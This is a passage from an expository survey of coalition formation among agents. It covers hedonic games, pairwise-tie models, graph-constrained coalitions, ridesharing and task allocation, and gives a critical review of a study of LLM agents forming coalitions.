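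If all agents prefer smaller groups at every activity, however, they can always reach a Nash-stable assignment. The agents arrive one at a time, and each takes the best option available. A newcomer makes one activity more crowded, which may drive out one participant. That participant moves to its best alternative and may drive out someone there, and so on. An agent that has just moved prefers its new activity even with the extra participant, so it stays there until the next newcomer arrives. Each arrival therefore causes at most one move per agent present, and n agents need at most n(n + 1)/2 moves, which is 465 for 30 agents.

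*Anonymous Hedonic Game for Task Allocation in a Large-Scale Multiple Agent System* (2017) assigns robots to tasks using their preferences over tasks and group sizes. It aims for Nash stability because a robot can then change tasks without the others' permission, which saves messages. However, a robot may also leave a task that cannot succeed without it, unless its preferences take that into account.

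People usually need their partners' consent. *Team Stability* (2026) models individuals who choose both projects and partners, and who can be on a team only if every member is willing to stay. Without this condition, the model predicts too many memberships that people would prefer to give up. With it, the potential function no longer rises at every step, because one agent's move can make another team unstable.

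### An experiment with language-model agents

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, tested whether agents built on large language models form Nash-stable coalitions. They used six agents, two each on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Each agent had scores between 0 and 1 for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic, and the agents formed coalitions to answer questions that needed these skills.

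An episode was one attempt to form coalitions for one question. In each round, the agents compared their present coalition with the alternatives, and at most one agent moved. The episode ended when no agent wanted to move or after 30 rounds. Guo and colleagues then asked each agent whether it would rather be in any of the other coalitions or alone, repeating each comparison three times. They counted the coalition structure as Nash-stable if no comparison produced a majority for moving. They ran 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six methods.

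In the standard method, the agents stated a preference directly. With chain-of-thought prompting, they were asked to reason step by step first. In Guo and colleagues' own method, Coalition-of-Thought, they were asked to reason about each member's skills, how well the skills complement each other, the likely performance, and the overhead of coordination.

| Method | Nash-stable episodes | Answer accuracy | Consistency of preferences |
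|---|---|---|---|
| Random coalitions | 28.3% | 0.58 | not measured |
| Standard prompting | 41.8% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Greedy choice | 52.1% | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Chain of thought | 58.4% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Several chains of thought and a vote | 62.7% | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that stability depends more on how consistent agents' preferences are than on how accurate they are. Consistency is how often an agent gives the same answer when asked to repeat a comparison. However, the methods that made preferences more consistent also made them more accurate, with a correlation above 0.99, so the two effects cannot be separated in their data.

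It is also unclear where the percentages come from. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), gives the same 73.2%, 58.4% and 41.8% for a set of games with 4, 8 and 16 agents. The article gives them for six agents, and reports 82.3% for four agents and 64.8% for eight.

### Testing the theory behind the experiment

Guo and colleagues prove that a Nash-stable structure exists if several conditions hold. One is that every move that benefits the mover also raises the total value, which gives the game a potential. Another is that an agent's decision error, roughly the difference in value below which its choices become unreliable, is less than half the smallest difference between any two payoffs it compares. They put that smallest difference at 0.082, so the error must be below about 0.04. They measured errors of 0.14 for Claude 3, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama 3, and acknowledge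 that the theorem therefore does not apply to any of these agents.

A second theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the agents reach a stable structure. The bound is the probability that the agents answer consistently multiplied by the probability that consistent agents reach a stable structure, which comes to 35% for Coalition-of-Thought. The observed rate of 73.2% is compatible with this bound, as any rate above 35% would be. One of the two factors, 0.90, is an estimate from the episodes. Replacing it with the theoretical minimum of 0.38 lowers the bound to about 14%.

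A more serious problem lies in the formula for a coalition's value. For each skill, the formula takes the highest score among the members. It averages these three scores and subtracts a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3 for k members. The members share the result equally. In Guo and colleagues' example with three agents, the first two have these scores:

- Agent 1: 0.68, 0.30 and 0.40
- Agent 2: 0.40, 0.65 and 0.30

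The pair has an average of (0.68 + 0.65 + 0.40)/3 = 0.58 and a cost of 0.37, which leaves 0.21, or 0.10 each. The example presents this as better than the 0.02 each that all three agents would get together, but it omits the option of working alone. Agent 1 alone has an average of 0.46 and a cost of 0.15, so it gets 0.31. Agents 2 and 3 get 0.30 and 0.34 alone, so no agent gains by joining any of the others.

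The six agents in the experiment would also do better alone. The formula gives each of them between 0.51 and 0.57 alone and at most 0.19 in any group. Even a pair with perfect scores in every skill would earn only 0.32 per member. All six working alone is therefore the only Nash-stable structure, and it has the highest welfare. An agent that followed the formula would leave any group at once, and a greedy method would always reach stability.

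The reported results are very different from this. The six agents formed 2.8 coalitions on average, and the greedy method produced a stable structure in only 52.1% of episodes. Under the formula, only one of the 203 possible structures is stable, yet 28.3% of the random structures passed the stability test. In one episode that Guo and colleagues describe as a success, agent 1 stops working alone and joins agents 2 and 3 because their skills complement its own. Under the formula, this move lowers agent 1's payoff from 0.57 to 0.04.

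The stated smallest difference between payoffs, 0.082, is also wrong. Agent 1 would get 0.182 in a pair with agent 2 and 0.185 in a pair with agent 3, a difference of only 0.003. The first theorem would then require a decision error below 0.002.

### Stability and useful teamwork

Guo and colleagues tested stability by asking the agents whether they would stay, so the 73.2% is how often all six said yes. This does not show that the agents had found the coalitions that were best for them, but it may still be useful, because a team whose members keep leaving gets little done.

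Accuracy is a more direct measure of useful work, and it was highest with Coalition-of-Thought. But Guo and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the best agent alone or of all six agents voting together, so it is unclear whether forming coalitions helped. Each coalition decided by majority vote, which cannot settle a disagreement between two members, and the average coalition had only 2.1 members.

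Greater stability sometimes came with lower accuracy. The greedy method was more stable than standard prompting but less accurate. With Coalition-of-Thought, six Claude 3 agents were stable in 81.2% of episodes and had an accuracy of 0.74, while the mixed group was stable in 73.2% and had an accuracy of 0.81. Raising the coordination cost in the formula by a third increased stability to 74.8% and lowered accuracy to 0.76.

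Guo and colleagues leave tests with newer models to future work. *Not Birds of a Feather* (Wang, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler choice with Claude Haiku 4.5. An agent with a task had to pick one of six partners and was told that they differed only in personality, not in ability. In 150 trials, agents without an assigned personality chose the conscientious partner 68.7% of the time. For creative tasks, they always chose the partner described as open to new ideas. They never chose the agreeable, extraverted or balanced partner.

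In another 225 trials, the choosing agent had a personality of its own. It picked a partner like itself only 11.1% of the time, less than the one in six expected by chance. Conscientious agents in particular tended to look for a partner who would contribute ideas or spot mistakes. These preferences are consistent, but they came from a few sentences of description, and Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the chosen partners did better work. The partners also had no choice in the pairing, so the study does not test whether any of the pairs would have been stable.

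When newer models bargain, they agree easily but often settle on plausible contracts without finding the trade-offs that would have made both sides better off. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) reports that between 0.6% and 8.2% of negotiations ran out of time, depending on the model. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had an overall score of 42.3, well below the theoretical maximum. Agents that choose coalitions could likewise agree to stay in a group that does poor work.

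One alternative is to define stability by the work instead of by the agents' preferences. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) calls an assignment stable if giving any single piece of work to another suitable agent would improve its value by at most a small margin. If every piece passes this test, reassigning all the work together cannot raise the declared overall value by more than that margin. The test uses observable evidence of what agents can do and excludes their unsupported claims about themselves. However, an agent that prefers another coalition can still leave, so a structure that passes this test need not be Nash-stable.

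## When relationships decide what a coalition is worth

The numbers that agents assign to one another in an additively separable game can also measure how well they work together, and an organizer can use them to form teams. *Forming Coalitions and Facilitating Relationships for Completing Tasks in Social Networks* (Sless, Hazon and colleagues, 2014) studies an organizer who has k tasks and needs exactly k coalitions, because fewer would leave tasks undone and more would leave some coalitions without a task. A longer version, *Forming k coalitions and facilitating relationships in social networks* (Sless, Hazon and colleagues, 2018), adds experiments and further proofs.

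The agents form a network. A tie between two agents has a positive weight if they work well together and a negative weight if they do not, and a pair of strangers has a weight of 0. A coalition is worth the sum of the weights between its members. The organizer can also pay to create a tie between two strangers, for example through a team-building exercise.

Suppose four agents have two tasks, and the ties between them are ab = 3, bc = 2, cd = 3 and ad = −1. The agents can split into two coalitions in seven ways.

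| Division | Ties inside coalitions | Ties cut | Ties inside if ac = 3 is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a,b}, {c,d} | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| {a,b,c}, {d} | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| {a}, {b,c,d} | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| {b}, {a,c,d} | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| {c}, {a,b,d} | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| {a,d}, {b,c} | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| {a,c}, {b,d} | 0 | 7 | 3 |

The best division is {a,b}, {c,d}, worth 6. All four together would be worth 7, but one task would go undone. If the organizer creates the tie ac = 3, the best division becomes {a,b,c}, {d}, worth 8. Agent d is worse off, because it loses its only good partner and has to do one of the two tasks alone. (Sless and colleagues count each tie twice, once for each agent, so their totals would be 12 and 16. This doesn't change which division is best.)

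### Cutting as little as possible

In every row of the table, the ties inside coalitions and the ties cut add up to 7, the total for the whole network, so the most valuable division is the one that cuts the least. Finding it is the minimum k-cut problem, which computer scientists had already studied.

If no tie is negative and k is fixed, a 1994 algorithm by Goldschmidt and Hochbaum finds the smallest cut in polynomial time. The problem is NP-hard if k can grow with the number of agents, even when every tie is positive.

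Negative ties make it hard to divide agents into even two coalitions. If every tie has weight −1, minimizing the total weight of the ties cut between coalitions means cutting as many ties as possible. This is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard.

Sless and colleagues show that the problem stays manageable for a fixed k if every negative tie involves at least one member of a small group of agents, whose size grows no faster than the logarithm of n, the total number of agents. An agent that nobody can work with adds only one member to this group, however many enemies it has, but ten agents who all dislike each other add nine.

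For two coalitions, a program can try every way of placing these few agents, which is only n ways if there are log₂ n of them. The other agents have no negative ties to one another, and their ties to the agents already placed pull them towards one side or the other, so a standard minimum-cut method can place them. Repeating this for k coalitions takes time that grows like n^(k²), which is n⁹ for three coalitions and n¹⁶ for four.

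The problem can also be solved in polynomial time, for any k and any number of negative ties, if the network has no loops, as in a strict hierarchy.

A smallest cut can staff tasks poorly because it tends to split off single agents. Suppose there are twelve agents and three tasks, and every pair of agents has a tie of 1. Three teams of four contain 18 ties, while a team of ten and two agents working alone contain 45. The second division therefore scores higher in the model, although it leaves two of the three tasks to one agent each. The model represents tasks only by their number, so no task can require a particular skill or team size. Sless and colleagues name skills as a subject for future work, and mention a minimum team size only for a variant with at least k coalitions.

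### Other games on weighted networks

If the agents can form any number of coalitions and all ties are positive, it is best to put everyone in one coalition. Negative ties make the problem much harder. *Optimal Coalition Structure Generation in Cooperative Graph Games* (Bachrach, Kohli and colleagues, 2013) shows that even if every tie is +1 or −1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor that grows more slowly than about √n, unless P = NP.

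The proof uses one popular agent with a tie of +1 to everyone else, while all other ties are −1. This agent needs a large team with few pairs of enemies. Finding one is nearly the same as solving the independent set problem, which also made choosing among many tasks hard.

Bachrach and colleagues give a constant-factor approximation for planar networks, which can be drawn without any lines crossing. One example is a network of countries in which only neighbours have ties.

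1. It divides the positive ties into at most three sets without loops, and each of these into two sets of separate stars. A star is a central agent with ties to several others.
2. It colours the agents with four colours so that no two linked agents match. The outer agents of a star then have at most three colours, and those of the same colour have no ties to one another. They can all join the central agent without bringing in a negative tie.
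3. This gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 divisions, which together include every positive tie at least once. The method picks the best one.

The best of the 18 divisions contains at least 1/18 of the total positive weight, and no division can be worth more than that total, so the best one is within a factor of 18 of the optimum. This guarantee is weak, but it does not get worse as the network grows.

*On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* (Deng and Papadimitriou, 1994) introduced the model in which a coalition's value is the sum of the ties between its members. Its example is a group of cities that share the income from the highways between them. All the agents work together, and the question is how to divide the reward.

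The Shapley value, which can be hard to compute in other games, is easy to compute here. Each agent gets half the weight of each of its ties, because the two agents in a tie are equally likely to join second, and whichever does adds the tie's whole weight. In the original four-agent network, which is worth 7, agents a and d get 1 each and agents b and c get 2.5 each.

Deng and Papadimitriou prove that the core is non-empty exactly when no cut has a negative total, and that the Shapley value is then in the core. If ad were −3 instead of −1, the cut between {a,b} and {c,d} would total −1. The four agents would earn 5 together, but the two pairs would earn a combined 6 if they worked separately, so any division of the 5 would leave at least one pair with less than it could earn on its own. Deciding whether a network has a negative cut is NP-complete.

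| Model | Coalitions | All ties positive | Many negative ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and Papadimitriou | one, which shares its reward | a stable payoff always exists | NP-complete to tell whether one exists |
| Bachrach and colleagues | any number | everyone together is best | best division hard even to approximate |
| Sless and colleagues | exactly k | best division easy to find for fixed k | best division NP-hard to find even for k = 2 |

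### Whether the agents would stay

In Sless and colleagues' model, agents receive the value of their own ties and cannot pay one another. The number of coalitions must stay at exactly k, so a group can leave only by joining another existing coalition, and only if everyone in the enlarged coalition gains. A division is in the "k-coalitions-core" if no group can do this and nobody would be better off alone.

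The division with the highest total welfare is safe from any group that leaves a single coalition. As with the single moves in the previous section, ties are mutual, so any move that benefits the whole group would also raise total welfare, which is impossible when it is already at its highest.

Agents from different coalitions can still upset it. Suppose agents 1 to 5 have three tasks and these ties:

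- 1 and 2: 4
- 4 and 5: 4
- 2 and 4: 3
- 2 and 3: 2
- 3 and 4: 2

The best division is {1,2}, {3}, {4,5}, worth 8. But if agents 2 and 4 join agent 3, they each get 3 + 2 = 5 instead of 4, and agent 3 gets 4 instead of 0. Agents 1 and 5 end up alone, so there are still three coalitions, but the total worth falls to 7.

A stable division can also be worth nothing even when a better one exists. Suppose the coalitions are {w,x} and {y,z}, and the only tie is between w and y. Agent w cannot join {y,z} because z would gain nothing, and w and y cannot leave together because that would create a third coalition.

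Deciding whether a core division exists is NP-hard for every fixed k above 2. The proof uses networks in which every tie is negative, so no agent will stay in a coalition with an enemy. A core division then exists exactly when the agents can be coloured with k colours so that no two enemies share one. This proof does not cover networks with few negative ties, although the 2018 article's abstract describes finding a core division as intractable there too. Checking a given division takes polynomial time if k is fixed and few agents account for the negative ties.

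Sless and colleagues tested 1,800 networks with 10 to 50 agents, and the best division was always in the core. They conjecture that when no tie is negative, a core division always exists and the best division is always in the core. The five-agent example disproves the second part. For a variant with limits on coalition size, *Social Aware Coalition Formation with Bounded Coalition Size* (2023) reports that a simple heuristic found a core division in each of over 100 million simulated games.

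### Paying for introductions

An organizer who can create ties has to choose the ties and the coalitions together, because a new tie is useful only if both agents are in the same coalition. Sless and colleagues solve this problem in three steps.

1. Give every pair of strangers a provisional tie, equal to what a new tie would add minus what it would cost.
2. Find the best division of this enlarged network.
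3. Create only the new ties that fall inside its coalitions.

In the four-agent example, suppose a new tie worth 3 costs 1 to create. The provisional ties ac and bd are then worth 2 each. The division {a,b,c}, {d} is worth 5 + 2 = 7, which is more than 6, so the organizer introduces a to c. (Introducing b to d and leaving a alone would be equally good.) If creating the tie cost 2, the organizer would gain nothing, although the tie is worth 3, because c has to give up its tie with d.

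The method takes polynomial time whenever finding the best division does. Choosing ties to make a particular division stable is harder. The organizer can stop a group from leaving by satisfying just one of its members, so it should look for agents that belong to many of the groups that would otherwise leave. Finding the fewest ties that keep all these groups from leaving is NP-hard. Adding ties can also reduce welfare. In one example by Sless and colleagues, adding every missing tie lowers the welfare of the stable division from 20 to 15.

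The first experiment involved 20 users of Slashdot, a website where people can mark each other as friends or foes. The organizer formed three coalitions and could create ties worth 1 to each agent, so each tie added 2 to welfare. Welfare after costs rose by 150% when a tie cost 0.5, by 100% when it cost 1, and by 47% when it cost 1.5. These gains are almost proportional to the net value of a tie (1.5, 1 and 0.5), so the organizer probably created about the same number of ties each time. The 2018 experiments showed this pattern too.

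The later experiments used four kinds of networks. Sless and colleagues also tested a greedy method that starts with all agents in one coalition and repeatedly makes the available cut with the lowest total edge weight until there are k coalitions. In the table, "strictly stable" means that no group can leave to join another coalition in a way that benefits at least one member of the enlarged coalition and harms none.

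| Network | What the ties represent | Best division strictly stable | Greedy method found the best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slashdot | friend and foe marks, from −2 to 2 | 83% | 194 of 200 |
| S1 | Facebook friendships among one organization's employees | 91% | 197 of 200 |
| Kronecker | a simulated collaboration network with few negative ties | 100% | 198 of 200 |
| Random | random numbers from −2 to 5 | 89% | not reported |

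The greedy method makes it practical to form four coalitions. With 20 agents, four of whom accounted for all the negative ties, the exact method took about 9 seconds to form three coalitions and almost 62 hours to form four. The greedy method's running time grows in proportion to k × n⁴, for k coalitions and n agents. It usually found the best division, but in one Slashdot network it fell 35.5% short of the best value, and Sless and colleagues prove that it can do arbitrarily badly.

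With four coalitions and 12 to 16 agents, the organizer created between 40% and 60% of the missing ties. Four teams of four would contain only 24 of the 120 pairs among 16 agents, or 20%, so the coalitions were probably very unequal, as in the example with a team of ten and two agents alone. The large gains in welfare show that the organizer added many ties within coalitions, but not that the coalitions would have done their tasks better. The model also assumes that every introduction produces a tie of known strength, which isn't guaranteed in a real team-building exercise.

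### One setting for a whole swarm

Designers of robots can choose the ties instead of measuring them. In *Tunable Spatial Task Allocation with Application to Maritime Swarms*, Thota, Paine and Bizyaeva (2026) assign the same tie, γ, to every pair of vehicles that communicate. They intend the method for surveying tuna crabs on the ocean floor. Underwater vehicles would first spread out over many sites and later gather where they find crabs.

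Each vehicle i has a preference zᵢⱼ for each site j, and keeps updating it using the score

αzᵢⱼ + γ Σₖ zₖⱼ − κdᵢⱼ,

where the sum covers the vehicles it communicates with, dᵢⱼ is its distance from the site, and α and κ are positive constants. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that strongly favour the highest one, and these shares shape the new preferences. The vehicle moves towards the sites it prefers. If γ is positive, a site becomes more attractive when others prefer it. If γ is negative, it becomes less attractive.

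Thota and colleagues simulated ten vehicles and ten sites, using the same starting positions each time. When γ was strongly negative, each vehicle went to a different site. As γ increased, the vehicles formed fewer and larger groups, until they all met at one site.

A sum of ties gives the same two extremes when the number of coalitions is not fixed: it is best for everyone to be alone if all ties are equal and negative, and together if they are equal and positive. Groupings between these extremes depend on the vehicles' distances from the sites. Thota and colleagues did not measure how well these groupings suit any particular set of tasks.

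A more realistic simulation tested how well the vehicles spread out. Ten vehicles had to cover ten sites in a square region of 6 km, with a communication range of 3.5 km and one broadcast every 30 seconds. In all three trials, every vehicle reached its own site, and the total straight-line distance from starting points to assigned sites was 4.5% to 16% above the minimum. The trials covered only complete dispersal, so they do not show whether the vehicles could form intermediate groups under the same conditions.

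The basic rule does not let an operator request, say, two vehicles at one site and none at another. Thota and colleagues add a price for each site that makes it seem farther away, and the price rises while too many vehicles favour the site. In a simpler simulation, the vehicles rearranged themselves after one site closed and another needed two vehicles. Sometimes one vehicle made the whole journey, but when prices changed more slowly, several vehicles each moved a short distance and displaced the next.

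### What pairs leave out

Describing 30 agents by their ties takes 435 numbers instead of over a billion coalition values, but ties cannot represent every set of coalition values. Suppose a medic, a driver and a translator can earn 10 together, but no two of them can earn anything. Every tie must then be 0, so the model values the trio at 0 too. Giving each pair a tie of 10/3 would correct the trio's value, but the model would then value each pair at 10/3 instead of 0.

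The four-agent table from the first section does not fit a sum of pairwise ties either, even if each agent also has a value of its own. Agents 1, 2 and 4 earn 30, 40 and 45 alone, or 115 in total. Agents 1 and 2 earn 20 less as a pair than they do separately, 1 and 4 earn 5 more, and 2 and 4 earn 15 less. Adding these ties to 115 gives 85, but the three agents earn 120 together.

Deng and Papadimitriou extend their model by putting weights on groups of three or more agents. As before, the Shapley value is easy to compute, because the members of each group share its weight equally, and the core is hard to analyse only when some weights are negative. But 30 agents can form 4,060 groups of three, and the modeller has to find a weight for each one that matters.

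Even the weights for pairs are hard to obtain. Friend marks on a website and Facebook friendships show who likes or knows whom, which may be a poor guide to how well two people would carry out a task. A more direct measure is what two agents achieve together minus what they achieve separately, but measuring this for 30 agents would take 435 trials in pairs. An organizer could instead estimate the weights from the results of past teams. This requires at least as many results as there are unknown weights, from teams with varied membership, and more if luck affects the results.

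Asking the agents about their ties takes less effort but lets them lie. Waxman, Kraus and Hazon (2021), in *Manipulation of k-Coalitional Games on Social Networks*, study an organizer who relies on such reports. They find that an agent that can hide some of its ties can manipulate every organizer objective they consider, even if it knows only its own neighbours and their neighbours.

For example, suppose four agents have two tasks and the ties pq = 3, ps = 2, qr = 4 and rs = 2, while p and r, and also q and s, have ties of −5. The best division is {p,s}, {q,r}, worth 6, in which p gets 2. If p hides its tie with s, this division appears to be worth only 4, so the organizer chooses {p,q}, {r,s}, worth 5. Agent p then gets 3, but total welfare falls by 1. *The Complexity of Manipulation of k-Coalitional Games on Graphs* (2024) also considers agents that misreport their ties only when this does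 not lower total welfare. Under that restriction, p would report its tie with s truthfully unless a different lie helped it without lowering total welfare.

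## When agents can work only with those they are connected to

In Sless and colleagues' model, strangers can join the same coalition but add nothing to each other's work. In other settings, strangers can't work together at all. Robots out of radio range can't coordinate, and some commuters will share a car only with people they know. Myerson's *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (1977) introduced the standard rule for such cases, that a coalition can form only if the network connects its members.

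Any two members of a coalition must be linked, either directly or through other members. If agent b has links to a and c, but a and c have no link to each other, then {a,b}, {b,c} and {a,b,c} can form. {a,c} can't, because a and c are connected only through b, who isn't a member. A coalition that satisfies this rule is called a connected coalition.

### Lines and stars

Suppose 30 agents form a line, and each is linked only to the agents next to it. A connected coalition is then an unbroken stretch of the line. There are 30 stretches of one agent, 29 of two, 28 of three and so on, for a total of 465 coalitions, compared with over a billion if any group of agents could form one.

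This makes it easy to find the best division. Let B(j) be the highest welfare that the first j agents can achieve, with B(0) = 0. Agent j's coalition must start at some agent i and end at j, so

B(j) = max [ B(i − 1) + v({i, …, j}) ],

where the maximum covers every i from 1 to j. If the four agents from the first section stand in the order 1–2–3–4, the calculation is:

- B(1) = 30
- B(2) = max(30 + 40, 50) = 70
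- B(3) = max(70 + 25, 30 + 55, 90) = 95
- B(4) = max(95 + 45, 70 + 80, 30 + 115, 140) = 150

The best division is again {1}, {2}, {3,4}. Finding it took 10 steps, compared with 40 for dynamic programming over all coalitions. With n agents, the method takes n(n + 1)/2 steps, which is O(n²). For 30 agents, that is 465 steps.

In a star, one central agent is linked to every other agent, and there are no other links. Every group that includes the centre is connected, and so is each other agent alone, so 30 agents can form 2²⁹ + 29 = 536,870,941 connected coalitions, about half of all coalitions. If the coalitions' values follow no pattern, an exact method has to look up nearly all of them.

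The line and the star both have 29 links and allow the same number of coalition structures, 2²⁹, because each choice of links to cut divides the agents differently. The line is easier to solve because the same few coalitions appear in many structures, so a program can reuse its results for them.

### When unlinked agents do not affect each other

A star is also easy if the coalition values are simple enough. In *Coalition Structure Generation over Graphs*, Voice, Polukarov and Jennings (2014) study values with a property called independence of disconnected members. This means that if agents i and j have no direct link, the amount i adds to a coalition does not depend on whether j is in it. The property holds when a coalition's value is the sum of the ties between its members.

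In a star, each outer agent then adds a fixed amount to the centre's coalition, whoever else joins. Suppose the centre is worth 10 alone, an outer agent is worth 4 alone, and the two are worth 17 together. The outer agent adds 7 by joining, more than the 4 it earns alone, so it should join. With 30 agents, 29 such comparisons give the best division.

The property also means that agents lose nothing by forming only connected coalitions. Rahwan and colleagues prove that a coalition with no links between its parts is worth the sum of what those parts are worth separately.

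For other networks, the running time depends on treewidth, which measures how far a network is from being a tree. A tree has a treewidth of 1, and a network in which all n agents are linked to one another has a treewidth of n − 1. Voice and colleagues' method takes roughly w^w × n steps for treewidth w, leaving out smaller factors. For a fixed treewidth, doubling the number of agents doubles the number of steps. But w^w grows quickly, from 27 for a treewidth of 3 to 10 billion for a treewidth of 10. The problem is NP-complete for planar networks in general, even when values are sums of ties.

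Many real tasks lack this independence. If a rescue needs a medic, a translator and a driver, and the medic and translator know each other only through the driver, the medic adds nothing without the translator. Independence also fails when coordination takes more effort in larger groups, because each new member makes it harder to add the next.

### Searching by merging along links

*Algorithms for Graph-Constrained Coalition Formation in the Real World* (Bistaffa, Farinelli and colleagues, 2016) presents a search method, CFSS, that allows for such costs. It starts with every agent alone and merges coalitions along the links. After exploring the structures in which the two ends of a link are together, it marks the link red and keeps those ends apart from then on. With three agents all linked to one another, it works as follows.

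1. It starts with {A}, {B}, {C}.
2. It merges A and B. Their links to C become a single link, and merging along that gives {A,B,C}.
3. It returns to the start, marks AB red, and merges A and C. B's links to A and C become a single link, which is red because A and B must stay apart. This branch ends with {A,C}, {B}.
4. It returns to the start again, marks AC red as well, and merges B and C. This gives {A}, {B,C}.

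CFSS has now visited all five structures once each. A program that tried every set of links would go through eight sets and reach {A,B,C} four times. CFSS also needs little memory, because it stores only the current branch.

To skip unpromising branches, CFSS splits the value of a structure into two parts, one that never falls when coalitions merge and one that never rises. It computes an upper bound for each branch by adding the first part, calculated as if all permitted mergers had taken place, to the second, calculated as if no more would.

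Suppose AB is worth 5, AC and BC are worth 1 each, and a coalition of k members has a coordination cost of k^1.3. All three agents together are worth 7 − 4.17 = 2.83. If A and B stay apart, the remaining ties are worth at most 2 and the costs are at least 3, so no such structure can be worth more than −1. CFSS can therefore reject both remaining branches, because −1 is less than the 2.83 already found.

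Bistaffa and colleagues tested CFSS on networks that grow one agent at a time, with each newcomer linking to a set number of existing agents. With 30 agents and two links per newcomer, CFSS examined 0.0045% of the possible structures when a coalition's value was its ties minus its coordination costs. It was about 10,000 times as fast as DyCE, a version of dynamic programming for connected coalitions. In another test, where households bought energy together, CFSS was 4.7 times as fast as DyCE with two links per newcomer but 44 times slower with three.

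Even a sparse network can allow a huge number of coalitions. With 50 agents and one link per newcomer, there were about 150 billion.

The largest energy test used consumption data from 2,732 British households. After 100 seconds, CFSS had a division guaranteed to cost at most about 12% more than the cheapest one. The test set the price of energy at 80 on the short-term market and 70 on the long-term one, so buying everything at the higher price would cost only 14% more than buying it all at the lower price. Even the starting division, with every household alone, was therefore close to that guarantee. C-Link, a greedy method with no guarantee, found better divisions in the same time. CFSS's divisions were 3% worse for 100 households and up to 9% worse for all 2,732.

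### Sharing rides with friends

Bistaffa, Farinelli and Ramchurn, in *Sharing Rides with Friends*, apply this method to commuters. Each carload is a coalition whose members must form a connected group in a social network, and one of them must have a car with enough seats. The driver travels from their own starting point to their own destination, picking up and dropping off passengers on the way.

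In one example, driver 1's 3 km trip passes rider 2's starting point and destination, while rider 3's trip is beyond the end of the driver's route. Each kilometre driven and each bus ticket costs 1. Travelling separately costs 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. If the driver takes rider 2, the total falls to 4. Taking rider 3 would mean driving 7 km, so rider 3 should take the bus.

Now suppose driver 1 and rider 2 know each other only through rider 3. They can't share a car unless rider 3 comes too, and that would cost 7. All three therefore travel separately for a total of 5, although two of them are going the same way.

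Bistaffa and colleagues simulated groups of 50 commuters, using GPS routes from Beijing and part of the Twitter network. The best plan cost 36.22% less than having everyone travel separately when half the commuters had cars, and 23.49% less when 10% did. A greedy method, in which each driver went to the nearest possible next stop, saved at most 19.55%.

These savings depend heavily on the assumed prices. A bus or train ticket cost €3 and fuel cost €0.06 per kilometre, so a driver could drive almost 50 km extra to save one ticket and still reduce the total cost. The commuters also had no time limits.

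*A cooperative game-theoretic approach to the social ridesharing problem* (Bistaffa, Farinelli and colleagues, 2017) adds preferred departure and arrival times and a cost for missing them. The savings were then much smaller, reaching 8.79% when 40% of commuters wanted to leave in the same two hours of a six-hour period, and 3.62% when departures were spread evenly. Widening only the drivers' time windows raised the saving by 6.28 percentage points, while widening only the riders' raised it by just 1.27.

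The Twitter users and the people who recorded the routes in Beijing were different people, so friends in the simulation were no more likely than strangers to live or work near each other. Real friends might save more. The experiments also compare ridesharing only with separate travel, so they don't show how much more the commuters could have saved by riding with strangers.

Finding the best plan for 100 commuters took up to about two hours when the commuters had no time limits and 30 seconds when they did, because time limits rule out many carloads. For 2,000 commuters, the program stopped after 100 seconds with a plan that cost at most 1.41 times the minimum. This guarantee is weak, because if the best plan saved 36%, a plan at this limit would save only about 10%.

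Bistaffa and colleagues divided each car's costs using the kernel, which balances the passengers' outside options. On average, drivers paid less than riders, and people with many friends paid less than people with few. Having more friends gives a person more cars to choose from, and so more power to bargain for a lower price. On a scale from the lowest to the highest payment in each car, the least connected passengers scored 171% higher than the best connected.

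### Recruiting only neighbours

Myerson's rule lets two agents work together through a third. De Weerdt, Zhang and Klos study a stricter rule in *Distributed Task Allocation in Social Networks*. Each task arrives at one agent, the manager, which can recruit only its direct neighbours. On the line a–b–c, agent b can recruit both of the others, but a can't recruit c.

De Weerdt and colleagues prove that finding the best allocation is NP-hard, and that fast algorithms cannot guarantee some approximation factors. Restricting agents to their connections doesn't remove the difficulty, because even if each task has its own manager with links to all the agents the task needs, the managers still compete for the same agents.

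Their algorithm builds on the Contract Net, in which managers announce tasks and other agents bid. It has no central planner, and each agent knows only about nearby tasks and resources. Relying on local information reduces communication but can lead to poor choices. Suppose manager A has a job worth 10 and can hire truck 1 or truck 2, while manager B has a job worth 9 and can hire only truck 1. If A hires truck 1, B's job goes undone and the total is 10, instead of the 19 possible if A had hired truck 2. A may be unable to tell that B needs truck 1.

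De Weerdt and colleagues tested the algorithm on random networks, on small-world networks, which have mostly local links and a few long ones, and on scale-free networks, in which a few agents have very many links. They report that it works well and can handle large problems.

The arrangement of links can matter more than their number. If a task needs a manager with two neighbours as helpers, 28 of the 30 agents on a line can manage it. In a star with the same number of agents and links, only the centre can. If tasks are equally likely to arrive at any agent, the line can handle far more of them, even though the star allows over a million times as many connected coalitions.

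In *Multiagent task allocation in social networks* (2011), de Weerdt and colleagues also consider agents that may lie about their resources. They show that an optimal algorithm can give these agents a reason to be honest, but that their faster greedy algorithm can't.

Suppose each of the two trucks receives the amount by which it raises the total. With an optimal algorithm, truck 1 works for B and receives 19 − 10 = 9. With the greedy choice above, it works for A and receives nothing, because truck 2 could have done that job. Truck 1 would do better to tell A that it is unavailable and work for B. De Weerdt and colleagues propose another algorithm for such agents, which groups them into clusters.

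### Changing the links

Agents that benefit from having many neighbours have a reason to change their links. Gaston and desJardins studied such agents in 2005. According to Bistaffa and colleagues, Gaston and desJardins' heuristic lets each agent modify the network using its own local reasoning, without considering what is best for the group.

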